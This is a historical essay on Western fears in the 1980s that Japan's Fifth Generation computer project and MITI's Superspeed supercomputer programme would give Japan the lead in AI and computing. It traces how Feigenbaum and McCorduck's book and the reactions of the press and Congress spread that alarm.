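# Western perceptions of a Japanese AI lead in the 1980s and how accurate they proved

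## What was the Fifth Generation project, and why was the West already worried about Japan?

The Fifth Generation Computer Systems project was a Japanese national research programme that ran from 1982 to 1992 and aimed to build computers able to reason from stored knowledge. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) planned and paid for it, and presented it to foreign researchers at a conference in October 1981. Many computer scientists, journalists and politicians in the United States and Western Europe saw it as a bid for world leadership in computing, above all in artificial intelligence (AI). Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and Pamela McCorduck, a science writer, made the best-known case for that view in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*. Western governments and companies soon started their own research programmes. The project ended without the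 Japanese lead in AI that many had feared.

### What MITI announced

Planning began in the mid-1970s, well before the conference, when MITI asked a Japanese computing centre to look into a machine that would break with existing designs. A study committee worked on the question from 1979 to 1981. Kahaner (1993), in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, reproduced accounts of this period by two Japanese insiders. The committee and its subcommittee met well over a hundred times and considered five kinds of technology, including large databases, workstations and supercomputers for scientific calculation, before settling on a plan.

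The plan combined inference, which means deriving new conclusions from stored facts and rules, with parallel processing, in which many processors work on a problem at once. Ordinary computers of the time carried out one instruction after another. MITI wanted a prototype with about a thousand processors in ten years, and it called what the machine would do "knowledge information processing".

The US Intelligence Community Staff's memo *Supercomputers* (January 1983) reproduced some of the project's more concrete targets. One was a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words. It would translate 90 percent of a text correctly, leave the rest to people, and cost at most 30 percent as much as human translation. Another was a set of programs that would give advice in areas such as medical diagnosis. Each would hold at least 10,000 rules and take questions in ordinary speech.

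Engineers numbered computer generations by their components: vacuum tubes in the first, transistors in the second, integrated circuits in the third, and much denser chips in the fourth. MITI instead defined its fifth generation by how the machine would work. The ministry chose the name to convey creative, pioneering technology, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. The numbering was also imprecise. In *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* (1984), the computer scientist Brian Gaines noted that some specialists doubted that there had ever been a fourth generation. He also cited a 1974 Western forecast of a fifth generation that would start in 1982, with magnetic-bubble memories and interactive languages but no mention of AI.

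### Rules, inferences and LIPS

The nearest thing to MITI's idea that already worked was the expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task such as diagnosis. Somebody has to get those rules out of the specialists' heads and write them down in a form the program can use, and that work is knowledge engineering. A single rule, with the inference a machine would draw from it, looks like this:

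- Rule: if a patient has a fever and a stiff neck, suspect meningitis.
- Fact: this patient has a fever and a stiff neck.
- Inference: suspect meningitis in this patient.

A useful expert system needs a great many such rules, and the conclusion of one can serve as a fact for the next.

Logic programming turns the same scheme into a general way of writing software. The programmer states facts and rules, the user asks a question, and the machine searches for a chain of inferences that yields the answer. The best-known logic programming language is Prolog. The approach came from Europe. In his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*, the Stanford AI pioneer John McCarthy (1983) credited logic programming to Alain Colmerauer in Marseille and Robert Kowalski in London. He added that some Japanese university scientists thought the project still relied too much on Western ideas.

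The project measured speed in LIPS, or logical inferences per second. The meningitis example is roughly one inference. MITI's target for the final prototype was 100 million to 1 billion LIPS. The charts attached to the Intelligence Community Staff memo equated one inference with 100 to 1,000 ordinary machine instructions, so the target was between 10 billion and 1 trillion instructions a second. The project's first machine, due in December 1983, was to reach 30,000 LIPS, as Gaines reported, so the plan required a speed-up of more than 3,000 times by the early 1990s. Even a very fast machine will draw useless conclusions if people have given it poor rules.

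### ICOT and its borrowed engineers

MITI and eight companies set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo in April 1982 to run the project. The companies were Fujitsu, Hitachi, Matsushita, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC, Oki, Sharp and Toshiba. Kazuhiro Fuchi directed the research. He came from MITI's Electrotechnical Laboratory and had spent a year in the 1950s helping to design an early computer at the University of Illinois. McCarthy called the project Fuchi's brainchild.

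ICOT had hardly any researchers of its own. Fuchi borrowed about 40 engineers and computer scientists, all under 35, for three years each. By April 1984 there were 42, of whom 35 came from the eight companies, four from the national telephone company NTT and three from MITI, according to Creative Computing (1984). More than half planned to stay past their three years. The Christian Science Monitor's *A byte closer to 'thinking' computer* reported that the staff had grown to 80-odd by 1986, and described Fuchi working in a corner of one large room among researchers in their twenties and thirties.

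ICOT was unusual for Japan because it put engineers from rival firms in one place, though it also hired the firms to build and test prototypes. In most MITI projects, each company did its share of the research in its own laboratory, according to *Foreign Information Technology Research and Development* (1985), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

The work fell into three stages:

| Stage | Fiscal years | Aim | Budget |
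|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982–84 | Basic technologies | about 8 billion yen |
| Intermediate | 1985–88 | Small and medium subsystems | about 22 billion yen |
| Final | 1989–92 | A complete prototype | about 25 billion yen |

MITI originally planned three years for the final stage, then added a fourth year for evaluation and improvements. ICOT waited until the end of each stage to plan the next in detail, so that it could take account of the results, and MITI had to secure funding from the Ministry of Finance each year. The total came to about 54 billion yen, which Ishikawa (1993) converted to $417 million in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*.

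Western readers in the early 1980s could find very different figures for the Fifth Generation project's budget. *Panic in Silicon Valley* (Palmer, 1983) put MITI's spending at $50 million over ten years, while the Office of Technology Assessment reported a planned $450 million for the first five. The initial stage actually cost about $35 million at the mid-1984 exchange rate.

### The Superspeed project

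MITI started a separate computer programme in January 1982, three months before ICOT opened, and Western accounts often confused it with the Fifth Generation project. The National Superspeed Computer Project (the Superspeed project) aimed to build a conventional supercomputer, a machine for very fast arithmetic in science and engineering. Its goal was 10 billion floating-point operations (additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part) a second, which *Japanese project aims at supercomputer that executes 10 gflops* put at about 20 times the speed of existing supercomputers. The deadline was fiscal 1989 and the budget was 23 billion yen, or roughly $100 million, according to *Overview of scientific computing system*, though the American intelligence charts gave $200 million.

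The Superspeed project directly challenged the American supercomputer makers Cray and Control Data in an existing market. ICOT's machines had no such market. Gaines wrote that the only comparable products were specialised American AI workstations that sold in small numbers. Scientists at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, treated the two projects separately in *Japanese supercomputer technology*, an article in the journal *Science*. They warned that both would probably succeed and that American military and economic research might come to depend on foreign supercomputers.

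Much of the press did not distinguish between the Fifth Generation and Superspeed projects, as Gaines complained at the time. They were easy to confuse because they shared a ministry, a government laboratory and a starting year, and all six companies in the Superspeed project also backed ICOT. The committee of 1979 to 1981 had itself discussed scientific supercomputers, and a list of fifth-generation specifications in the magazine *Byte* in May 1982 included a processor for up to 100 billion floating-point operations a second. Even the Office of Technology Assessment, which described ICOT carefully, presented new Fujitsu and Hitachi supercomputers as a major step in Japan's effort to build fifth-generation computers. The confusion matters for judging the alarm because anyone who made this mistake would count a fast Japanese supercomputer as evidence that Japan was ahead in machines that reason.

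### Japan's industrial standing around 1980

Steel, electronics, machinery and cars brought in over 80 percent of Japan's export earnings in 1981, according to *Foreign Industrial Targeting and Its Effects on U.S. Industries*, a report to Congress by Suomela, Cunningham and colleagues (1983). Japan had taken the lead in car production. Its consumer electronics companies had moved from radios to televisions to video recorders, usually starting from American inventions. Bell Laboratories supplied the transistor and RCA the licences for colour television, and Japanese firms improved the products and drove down the cost. By the early 1980s only the United States made more electronics than Japan.

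Memory chips worried Americans in the computer business most. The newest type, the 64K, held about 64,000 bits of data. In 1981, Japanese firms had 38 percent of the world market for the older 16K chip and 70 percent of the market for the 64K, according to Palmer. The price of a 64K chip fell from $25–30 to about $7.75 during that year, and by early 1982 several Japanese firms were quoting $5. Twelve American companies had made 16K chips, but only five made the 64K. Palmer took many of these numbers from the American chip makers' trade association, which was asking Washington for help. He wrote for the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank that opposed such help. He disputed the association's remedies and its account of the causes, but he accepted that the American firms had done badly.

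The Hitachi engineer Makimoto recalled in *World Top Position in DRAM* that in December 1981, two months after MITI's conference, *Fortune* magazine put Japan's share of the 64K chip market at 69.5 percent. The magazine warned that losing that market would also endanger the American computer industry.

Japan dominated one important component, but it was a distant though fast-growing second in the computers that used it. In 1982 the United States produced $33.6 billion worth of computers and Japan $7.2 billion, according to trade statistics compiled by the Office of Technology Assessment. Japanese production had grown 21 percent in a year, against 12 percent for American production, and American imports of Japanese computer equipment had jumped 88 percent to $729 million. But Japan still bought slightly more computer equipment from the United States than it sold there, and American firms kept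 their overall lead in semiconductors.

### Why people believed MITI

MITI was known abroad for picking winners. Foreigners spoke of "Japan Inc.", as if the ministry and the big companies were one firm with one strategy, and Japan's success in memory chips seemed to prove them right. In 1976 MITI had brought competing manufacturers into a four-year research programme on very large-scale integration (VLSI), which meant packing ever more circuits onto a chip. The government put in $150 million and industry $200 million. The Office of Technology Assessment credited the programme with the world's first 64K memory chip. To observers in California, it looked as if MITI had chosen a technology and made rivals cooperate, and five years later Japan had 70 percent of the market. Now MITI had chosen AI and was bringing many of the same companies together again.

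MITI's actual record was patchier. It tried to merge the Japanese carmakers into three groups and failed. In the 1950s it refused Sony, then a small electronics company, permission to buy the rights to make transistors, on the ground that the technology did not justify the foreign currency, and took two years to change its mind. Even in chips, MITI's VLSI programme does not explain every success, since Oki, which Palmer described as Japan's fastest-growing producer of the 64K, had no part in it. Suomela and colleagues concluded that government targeting had played only a small role in some of Japan's export successes. They objected that people picked successful industries in successful countries and then asserted that targeting explained the success.

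Still, it was reasonable to take a MITI announcement seriously. The Japanese government paid for only about 6 percent of the country's research on information processing in 1980, but its choice of a field had more influence than its funding. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that once MITI had singled out an industry, banks lent to it more readily, and customers and suppliers gave it preferential treatment.

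The inference from chips to AI was much weaker. With the 64K chip, Japanese engineers had refined an existing product, which was what they did best. ICOT's goals required original research, where the Japanese record was thin. Of the 15 basic discoveries in genetics and computer technology on an official Japanese list, nine were American and two Japanese. MITI's officials knew this, and they wanted the project partly because Japan had caught up with foreign computer technology and was running out of foreign ideas to improve on.

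The timing of the news added to Western concern. The United States was in the recession of 1981–82, and its industrial productivity had stagnated. Western countries were, in McCarthy's phrase, "ready for another bout of viewing with alarm", and journalists had tired of the energy crisis. AI was also getting one of its periodic rounds of publicity, with better reason than before, because companies had begun to pay for expert systems. Many computer scientists were surprised that a government would put AI at the centre of a national plan, since the field had no such standing in the West. But Gaines wrote that Japan's record in cars and semiconductors made its high-technology planning credible.

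## What did Feigenbaum and McCorduck claim in their 1983 book?

Feigenbaum, who had pioneered expert systems at Stanford and had extensive contacts in Japan, saw MITI's AI plan early. In *The Fifth Generation*, Feigenbaum and McCorduck (1983) argued that the plan mattered to the wealth and power of nations. They claimed that knowledge was becoming the main source of wealth, and that Japan, with few natural resources, had to lead in knowledge and was using the Fifth Generation project to do so. They concluded that the United States needed a large programme of its own.

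### How the book was written and sold

The book grew out of a phone call in the spring of 1982. McCorduck was complaining that her book on computer graphics was about to fall through, and Feigenbaum told her that the Japanese were putting big resources into AI and might leap ahead. McCorduck (2019) recalled in *This Could Be Important* that her agent sent a proposal to sixteen publishers and held an auction on 31 March, which Addison-Wesley won. Several of the interested publishers had turned down her earlier history of AI.

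Feigenbaum supplied most of the ideas and McCorduck did the writing. He had been lecturing about the Japanese plan all over the country, so often that his doctor told him to travel less. He gave the lectures to McCorduck instead, while she took notes and asked questions. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Edward Feigenbaum* (2007), he estimated that these sessions took dozens of hours, maybe hundreds. He also said he wanted to reach business people and the members of Congress and officials who would have to pay for AI research.

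McCorduck typed a first draft that spring and early summer, before making her first trip to Japan, where she and Feigenbaum visited ICOT and several of the companies behind it. The editing went so badly that at one point the two told Addison-Wesley they were withdrawing the book and would return the advance. When the book appeared, they made the publisher recall it to fix a blunder on the cover.

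Feigenbaum recalled that the book sold about 500,000 copies, counting paperbacks and translations, and said that 25,000 would have been a big sale for a book of this kind. His total must be rough, since it includes unauthorised editions. A British edition followed in 1984 with an endorsement from the electronics entrepreneur Clive Sinclair, according to *Computers that think in Japanese?*, Birss's review in a New Zealand newspaper. Tse (1990), in *The Fifth Generation*, still recommended a Hong Kong translation to young Chinese readers.

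### Knowledge as the new source of wealth

*The fifth generation* (1984), a condensed version of the book for the magazine *Creative Computing*, started from Adam Smith and argued that a nation's wealth had depended on land, labour and capital but would in future depend on information, knowledge and intelligence. Feigenbaum and McCorduck took much of this from Daniel Bell, a Harvard sociologist who had forecast a "postindustrial" society organised around theoretical knowledge.

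Feigenbaum and McCorduck drew their evidence from changes in the American workforce. Feeding the country took nearly 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and 3 percent by the early 1980s. Labour economists expected factory work to fall similarly, from 25 percent of the workforce to 4 or 5 percent in less than fifty years. Nearly everyone else would work in services or with information. A machine that made those people far more productive would therefore change most of the economy, and Feigenbaum and McCorduck expected productivity gains of "orders of magnitude", meaning tenfold, a hundredfold or more.

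Feigenbaum and McCorduck compared AI in the early 1980s to the car in 1890. They likened expert systems to hand-built horseless carriages, which were awkward to start and steer but already different in kind from wagons, and ordinary computers to mere bicycles. They said the Japanese planned to do for intelligent machines what Henry Ford did for cars, and to supply the equivalent of roads and petrol stations as well.

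Feigenbaum and McCorduck also used the car to explain why speed mattered so much. Driving is only about ten times faster than walking, yet it transformed people's lives, and the planned jump in computing was far larger. Thornburg (1983), in *The Fifth Generation*, a column for home-computer owners, gave figures to go with the book. An Apple II managed about 100 LIPS and the big computers of the day no more than 100,000, while the Japanese target was up to a billion.

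The comparison is weakest on the knowledge itself. Knowledge engineering was slow work, as Feigenbaum knew well. Pankuch (1984) summarized the book's description of it in *The Fifth Generation*, a review for chemistry teachers. The specialist begins by giving the textbook method, and a program built on it usually performs poorly. The knowledge engineer then has to watch what the specialist actually does, including when he ignores the textbook. Many people in the field thought that expert systems could not succeed widely until machines took over this job. Feigenbaum and McCorduck claimed that the Japanese project would eliminate the difficulty of putting human knowledge into machines, along with awkward programming languages and incompatible programs. Much of their argument depends on eliminating that first difficulty, because a faster machine still needs good rules.

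### Why it had to be Japan

Japan had 110 million people in an area smaller than Montana, with little farmland and almost no natural resources, and it depended on exports. Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote that to stay competitive, it had to raise productivity in the parts of its economy that had fallen behind, such as farming, fishing, services and management. They even said that the nation's survival was at stake.

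Feigenbaum and McCorduck did not think the lack of natural resources would hold Japan back. Oil exporters had squandered their revenues and suffered inflation and falling farm output, while Japan had grown rich without oil. Its strength was an educated population. Japan sold about as many newspapers as the United States with half as many people, and its children did well in mathematics and science. The book also cited Ezra Vogel's *Japan as Number One*, which credited Japanese success above all to a collective pursuit of knowledge.

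Pressing need and excellent schools do not guarantee that a country will invent what it needs. Feigenbaum and McCorduck's best answer to this objection was Fuchi, ICOT's research director. In their account, he had given up a secure government post shortly before he qualified for a pension, and he wanted to rid Japan of its reputation for copying. When his engineers brought him a two-year schedule for the prototype hardware, which they already considered reckless, he flew into a rage and told them to try for eighteen months. The story shows Fuchi's determination but gives little evidence about whether anyone at ICOT knew how to make a computer understand speech.

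Feigenbaum and McCorduck argued that Japan would profit in two ways if the project worked. It would package knowledge and sell it abroad, much as other countries sold energy or food. It would also use that knowledge to design and manufacture its ordinary goods, which would then beat the competition in markets unrelated to computers. MITI wrote in its own documents of gaining "bargaining power". Feigenbaum and McCorduck reported that the government planned to spend about $450 million over the decade, which was close to the eventual total, and that it expected companies to match or double that.

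### What the United States stood to lose

The United States had invented most of this technology and was still ahead. *The great race*, an August 1983 review in the Christian Science Monitor, reported that the book put the American lead at two to three years and warned that "we are squandering our lead at the rate of one day per day". Taken literally, that rate would use up the lead by about 1986. It would also require American research to stand still while the Japanese moved at full speed.

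Britain and France were already drawing up plans in response to Japan's, while the US government had none. Feigenbaum and McCorduck blamed the American delay on a national dislike of group projects and a suspicion of any government role in business, not on the country's researchers. They thought the delay especially dangerous in computing, where prices halved and power doubled about every two years.

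The book's most quoted warning, in its opening pages, was that without a response America would end up as "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018), a history of AI's booms and busts, reproduces the line. Feigenbaum and McCorduck reasoned that the United States was already losing cars and steel to foreign competitors, and that if it lost the information business too, it would be left mainly with its farms. On the same pages they called for a national plan, which they likened to a space shuttle programme for knowledge systems.

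### The defence chapter

Six of the book's 275 pages dealt with "AI and the National Defense". The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum quoted them at length in a hostile review for The New York Review of Books in October 1983. Feigenbaum and McCorduck opened with a recent air battle in which, they wrote, Israel had shot down 79 Syrian aircraft and lost none. They credited this mostly to skilful human management of the electronic battle. They expected computers to take over that task, and the weapons of the 1990s to make the smart weapons of 1982 look like wind-up toys.

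Feigenbaum and McCorduck also argued that, as military hardware grew more expensive, intelligent weapons that hit their targets precisely would let the Pentagon buy and use fewer of them. To get such weapons, the Defense Department needed early access to new computer technology and enough influence over its development to make it suit military systems. An industry based in Japan would offer neither, and they complained that the Japanese had a "casual attitude toward secrecy" about technology. The fear seems to be of leaks. They did not suggest that Japan, an American ally, would use such weapons against the United States.

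The military argument takes up only a short chapter, but it mattered more than that suggests. Feigenbaum and McCorduck quoted a Pentagon official who offered to fund an American fifth-generation project if someone could think of a good defence application. They replied that there were other compelling reasons to have one. Yet in their final appeal for a large American project, in a passage that Garvey quoted, they called it "essential to the national defense". Schlossstein (1983), in *Fifth Generation (Book Review)*, concluded that the defence implications alone justified taking AI seriously.

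### Six claims to check

Feigenbaum and McCorduck often reported a Japanese plan and endorsed it in the same breath. They quoted one sweeping passage from the official announcement, for instance, and described its optimism as "justified". They should not have to answer for every target that MITI set, but they did commit themselves to these six claims:

1. The project would largely meet its goals in ten years. McCarthy read the book as predicting "substantial success". The authors expected the new technology to give Japan an "unequivocal advantage" over other countries, possibly by the mid-1990s.
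2. Knowledge engineering would dominate computing by the 1990s. This is McCarthy's wording for one of the book's two main points. The authors' own version was that Japan would turn the intelligent machine into a mass-market product.
3. The machines would reason and would understand speech and text. The book's jacket promised computers that could draw conclusions, make judgments and "even understand the written and spoken word", as The New York Review of Books quoted it. In the condensed version the authors added understanding pictures, conversing in ordinary language and learning.
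4. Japan would lead the knowledge industry and "thereby become the dominant industrial power in the world", in the words that Garvey quoted from the opening pages.
5. The United States would fall behind in computing unless it made a comparable effort.
6. Technology vital to American defence could "slip away to the Japanese or to anyone else".

These claims have to be judged separately. Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote that success, "even partial", would put Japan far ahead in the world's information business, so ICOT could miss most of its targets without refuting the prediction of Japanese dominance. The claim about America falling behind is conditional, and once the United States started large programmes of its own, nobody could directly observe what would have happened without them. The military claim is even less definite, since it is only about what could happen.

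Some of the book's more colourful passages should not be counted among its claims. The best known describes a "geriatric robot" that bathes old people, takes them out into the sun and never tires of their stories. McCorduck later wrote that she added it because the book was getting too technical, and that she had flagged it as a joke.

### What the authors thought might go wrong

Feigenbaum and McCorduck were not certain that the project would succeed. They called it a "visionary national gamble", though one with better odds than it seemed to have. They acknowledged that the Japanese had little experience in innovative software or knowledge engineering, the two fields the project depended on most. At ICOT in August 1982, they reported, the researchers sat at long tables and shared a couple of Apple IIs, two or three minicomputers and a few terminals. They remarked that most American graduate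 students would have turned up their noses at this setup.

They also reported discontent among the staff. Some companies had lent people only under pressure from MITI and expected the project to end in international embarrassment. A minority of the researchers agreed. They thought the goals far too ambitious, disliked having nobody to tell them what to do, and resented the grubby work of designing and coding. Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote that within two months colleagues were asking Fuchi to deal with the dissenters, whom he hoped to win over.

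The doubts sound more serious in McCorduck's memoir. She recalled managers at Hitachi saying that MITI had "made them do it" and that they would willingly take up AI only once IBM thought it worth doing. NEC, however, was determined to make the project succeed. She remembered finding the whole enterprise "terribly fragile". She published the memoir 36 years after the book, when she knew how the project had ended, so it is weak evidence of what she thought in 1982. But the version printed in the 1980s already mentioned the reluctant companies, so a careful reader could have worried about them at the time.

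None of this changed Feigenbaum and McCorduck's conclusion, largely because they did not think Japan needed to succeed completely. Schlossstein reported their view that even a failed project would yield enormous spin-offs in computing, telecommunications, robotics and defence. That was a reasonable view of a big research programme, but it also meant that setbacks in Japan would give Americans little reason to relax.

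Their tone was milder in places than the agrarian warning suggests. They wrote that they had "resisted calling this a crisis" and preferred to see an opportunity for the United States to revitalise itself and to join Japan and other countries in the work. They took the title of their epilogue from a saying attributed to the physicist Niels Bohr, that it is hard to predict, especially the future. They also admitted that they could not imagine the full consequences of reasoning machines.

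They were also flexible about what an American project should look like. According to The Christian Science Monitor, they set out several options: muddle through and do nothing, form industrial consortia, start a joint venture with the Japanese, concentrate on software, or found a national laboratory for knowledge technology. They strongly favoured the laboratory. Reviewers disagreed about how much central control they wanted. Birss described a centrally planned drive on the scale of the space programme, whereas McCarthy, who thought such a plan would be disastrous for research, called Feigenbaum and McCorduck "properly cautious" about the form of the project. Their shuttle comparison indicates the size of the effort more than who should run it, though it can be read as Birss read it. In the condensed version, they did not insist on any particular plan. They asked for optimism, energy and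 audacity, and wanted the country to start at once.

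## How did the alarm spread through the profession, the press and Congress?

The alarm began with the foreigners who attended MITI's conference in October 1981, more than a year before Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book came out in 1983. It spread from computer scientists to government committees and newspapers, and merged with a separate worry about Japanese supercomputers for scientific calculation. By the end of 1983, someone who warned Congress or the public about "supercomputers" could mean machines for very fast arithmetic, machines that reason, or both.

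### From Tokyo to the profession

Britain quickly turned the news into policy. Japan had invited the British to take part in the project, and the Department of Industry sent a mission of academics, civil servants and business people to the conference in Tokyo. The mission came back opposed to joining. The British computer maker ICL had been negotiating with Fujitsu to survive, and those talks suggested that the two countries could work together only in narrow areas that individual companies had agreed on. The mission concluded that Britain would do better to imitate the Japanese approach, and a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom began planning a British programme.

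American visitors brought home reports too. One was Richard Dolen of the Office of Naval Research, who came to see the project as an urgent challenge to American dominance of computing. He appears in an April 1983 article by Edward Edelson, science editor of the Daily News. rbielak's *Blast from the past* transcribes the article from a clipping.

In August 1982 David Brandin, president of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists, devoted his letter to members to the Fifth Generation project. The letter took the news well beyond the AI researchers who had been following the project. Specialists were already discussing both the project and the response to it, and Warren (1982) gave readers of AI Magazine a personal view of both in *A View Of The Fifth Generation and Its Impact*.

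### The supercomputer scientists

Many of the people who worried about Japanese computers in 1982 were concerned with supercomputers rather than AI. In April, a joint committee of the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Defense Department asked for a workshop on large-scale scientific computing. More than a hundred specialists attended in June, and a panel of fifteen under Peter Lax, a New York University mathematician, wrote up the results. *Report of the Panel on Large-Scale Computing in Science and Engineering* (Lax, 1982) called the findings "alarming" and warned that American dominance of the supercomputer market "may soon be a thing of the past".

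The panel could point to machines announced by Hitachi and Fujitsu that looked comparable to the best American ones. When NASA asked for a very fast computer to simulate airflow, neither of the two competing American vendors could promise to meet the specification.

Its comparison of spending was weaker. The panel estimated that the United States spent $20–40 million a year developing supercomputers beyond the then-current class, and compared this with $200 million for Japan's Superspeed project. But the Japanese figure covered the whole project, which was to run for about eight years. That averages $25 million a year, which is within the range estimated for the United States. Japanese companies were also investing their own money, so the true gap is hard to know, but these figures do not show that Japan was outspending the United States.

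The panel also said the Superspeed project aimed to build a machine a thousand times faster than current ones. A few weeks later the Department of Energy said the goal was a hundred times faster. The department's figure is right if the comparison is with the Cray-1, the standard American supercomputer, which peaked at about 100 million operations a second. Newer American machines were already several times faster than the Cray-1.

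Much of the panel's complaint was about the federal government, which had cut its support for university computing in the 1970s. No American university ever got the leading scientific computer of the early 1970s, although several foreign universities did, and by 1982 only two American universities had a supercomputer. The panel wanted a "National Program" of better access, training, software research and hardware development, and it left the budget and organisation to the agencies. Its concerns were aircraft wings, weather and weapons design, and its findings did not cover machines that reason.

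A few people spread this warning through several channels. The Los Alamos scientists Buzbee, Ewald and Worlton published their article on Japanese supercomputers in *Science* nine days before the date on the Lax report. Buzbee also wrote a paper for that report explaining why the government should support supercomputer development, and charts from Los Alamos went to the intelligence agencies in January 1983. The Energy Department's laboratories, including Los Alamos, had 36 percent of the country's supercomputers, so these scientists knew the subject well but also stood to gain from a government programme. An official who saw the warning in all three documents could easily have mistaken it for three independent assessments.

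### A White House committee without a consensus

George Keyworth, President Reagan's science adviser, set up an interagency committee on supercomputers in December 1982. It met on 24 January 1983, with officials from defence, energy, space, weather, science and intelligence agencies. Two days later an Intelligence Community Staff memo reported that opinions had "differed dramatically" and that the meeting had reached no consensus. It also reported no strong commitment to government involvement in the next supercomputer, or to any concentrated reaction to the Japanese.

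The follow-up questions show that some officials were beginning to confuse supercomputers with Fifth Generation computers. Doug Pewitt, the White House official who chaired the meeting, asked separately what the government should do about Japan's bid for leadership in supercomputers and how to coordinate research on AI and Fifth Generation computers. The intelligence staff instead asked its agencies about "the fifth generation supercomputer" and whether they needed a "big number cruncher" or "an even bigger and more complex AI-based machine", as though an AI machine were a larger supercomputer.

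The agencies gave differing replies, which the Intelligence Community Staff collected in March. The Department of Energy feared having to buy supercomputers abroad and proposed that the government pay for competing American designs. The weather agency's representative asked whether buying only American machines would slow innovation and raise prices. NASA complained that American export controls were giving foreign markets to foreign manufacturers. NSF observed that the committee's members did not seem to favour funding supercomputer development directly.

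The most surprising answer came from Robert Cooper, the director of DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, who wrote that if the Japanese seized the entire supercomputer market, "it would affect the Defense Research community not at all". He explained that defence laboratories hardly used such machines because they lacked the money and qualified staff. The intelligence official who forwarded the replies would not support Cooper's views and added, "I cannot even explain them".

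DARPA's official reply, which Cooper signed at about the same time, helps explain his position. It said the Defense Department expected to need a new kind of very fast machine for handling symbols, which would rely heavily on AI and which industry did not yet know how to build. DARPA therefore cared about the kind of computer ICOT was developing and was not worried about Japanese numerical supercomputers. The intelligence agencies, however, used supercomputers to break codes, so a foreign takeover of that market threatened them directly.

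The staff's draft recommendations nonetheless asked the Director of Central Intelligence to support a government role in developing "the fifth generation supercomputer". The staff's own inventory suggests that Japan was far behind as a user of these machines. Of the 61 leading supercomputers installed or on order, 42 were in the United States and two, both Cray-1s, were in Japan.

The intelligence staff had blurred Fifth Generation computers with supercomputers, but one of the committee's working groups, under the federal science council (FCCSET), later separated them. The group's report, *Recommended Government Actions to Retain U.S. Leadership in Supercomputers* (1983), left out Fifth Generation computers because they are not normally defined as supercomputers. The group wanted American machines at least 200 times as powerful as current ones within the decade, and a government guarantee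 to buy three of each system that met the goal. It was worried about NEC, which was promising a machine for 1985 with a peak of 1.3 billion operations a second, against 800 million for the forthcoming Cray-2.

### What newspapers and magazines told the public

Edelson's Daily News article of April 1983 is a good example of how the story reached ordinary readers. He described the Fifth Generation project's goal as "supercomputers that can see, listen, talk and think". He contrasted Feigenbaum, who saw an urgent challenge, with Jacob Schwartz of New York University, who thought the Japanese goals unrealistic. But both men said that American research was fragmented and that, unless Americans got organised, the dominant supercomputers and thinking programs of the future would probably be Japanese.

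Schwartz had also sat on the Lax panel and helped write its proposal for developing very fast computers, so he could take the Japanese challenge in supercomputers seriously while doubting the one in AI. Readers of the article would have had trouble seeing this distinction, because it called both kinds of machine supercomputers.

Headline writers favoured the same word. Miller (1985), in *Fifth Generation Supercomputers*, a study of the international competition, listed many of the articles of these years. They include:

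| Date | Publication | Headline |
|---|---|---|
| 16 December 1982 | Financial Times | "Super Breed Seen as Key to Leadership" |
| 2 April 1983 | National Journal | "The Latest Target of the Japanese - U.S. Preeminence in Super Computers" |
| 5 April 1983 | Washington Post | "Japan's Super Computer Boss; Heads Efforts to Leapfrog U.S. Technology" |
| 6 July 1984 | Washington Post | "Super Computer Now; 'Thinking Machine' May be on the Way" |
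| 18 November 1984 | Reuters | "Japan's Pride at Stake in Super Computer Race" |
| 26 December 1984 | Christian Science Monitor | "Japan Drive to Build 'Thinking' Computer Brings Out the Critics and the Competitors" |

Headlines show the vocabulary that readers met, though they are a poor guide to what the articles argued. The Post's July 1984 headline even suggested a sequence, with the supercomputer first and the thinking machine next. Not all the coverage was alarmed. Miller's list also includes a 1983 journal article on "The dangers of Fifth-Generation Ballyhoo" and an Industry Week column called "The Problem Isn't Japan".

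Newsweek made the Japanese computer challenge its cover story on 4 July 1983. The magazine also carried a warning from Michael Dertouzos, who directed the computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Physics Today* (May 1984) paraphrased him as describing the threat as another Pearl Harbor waiting to happen. It dated his remark to a few weeks before the congressional hearings of November 1983, which would put it well after the July cover. The comparison to a surprise attack was strange, because MITI had announced its plan at a conference to which it invited foreigners.

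In the business press, BusinessWeek's *The Battle of the Supercomputers* (17 October 1983) reported an "all-out challenge" from Hitachi and Fujitsu in scientific supercomputers. It said they would deliver machines faster than the American ones by 1984 and planned to lead the industry by 1990. By May 1984 each company had delivered a machine to a Japanese university. *Physics Today* called the machines fast, "but not out of the US ballpark", and reported that analysts had misjudged their speeds, partly because the Japanese designs did much better on some kinds of calculation than on others.

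The profession's own journal was more careful than most newspapers. *Communications of the ACM* ran a group of articles on the Fifth Generation in 1983. *Spelunking CACM, Vol. 26 (1983)* (2026), a blogger's tour of that year's issues, describes them. They included a trip report by the logic programmer Ehud Shapiro, who joked about the rivalry between Prolog and Lisp, the language most American AI researchers used. Another was an interview about the American response with Bobby Ray Inman, the retired admiral who ran the research consortium MCC. McCorduck wrote the opening article, *Introduction to the fifth generation*. Its summary lists the new computers "alongside national projects in supercomputing and robotics", so she, at least, told readers that these were separate efforts.

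### Congress takes it up

On 14 April 1983 the Senate Finance Committee heard a broader warning, about advanced technology in general. A National Research Council panel of 22 people from business, banking, labour, law and the universities had studied foreign competition in the field for more than a year. According to the committee's hearing record, *National Research Council Report on International Competition in Advanced Technology* (1983), the panel warned that American companies often found themselves competing against whole countries, and it singled out Japan and France. John Steiner, a Boeing vice president on the panel, told the senators that the next decade might decide whether the nation "shall lead or shall observe the progress of the world". Senator Charles Grassley went further, writing that the nation "is losing its competitive edge".

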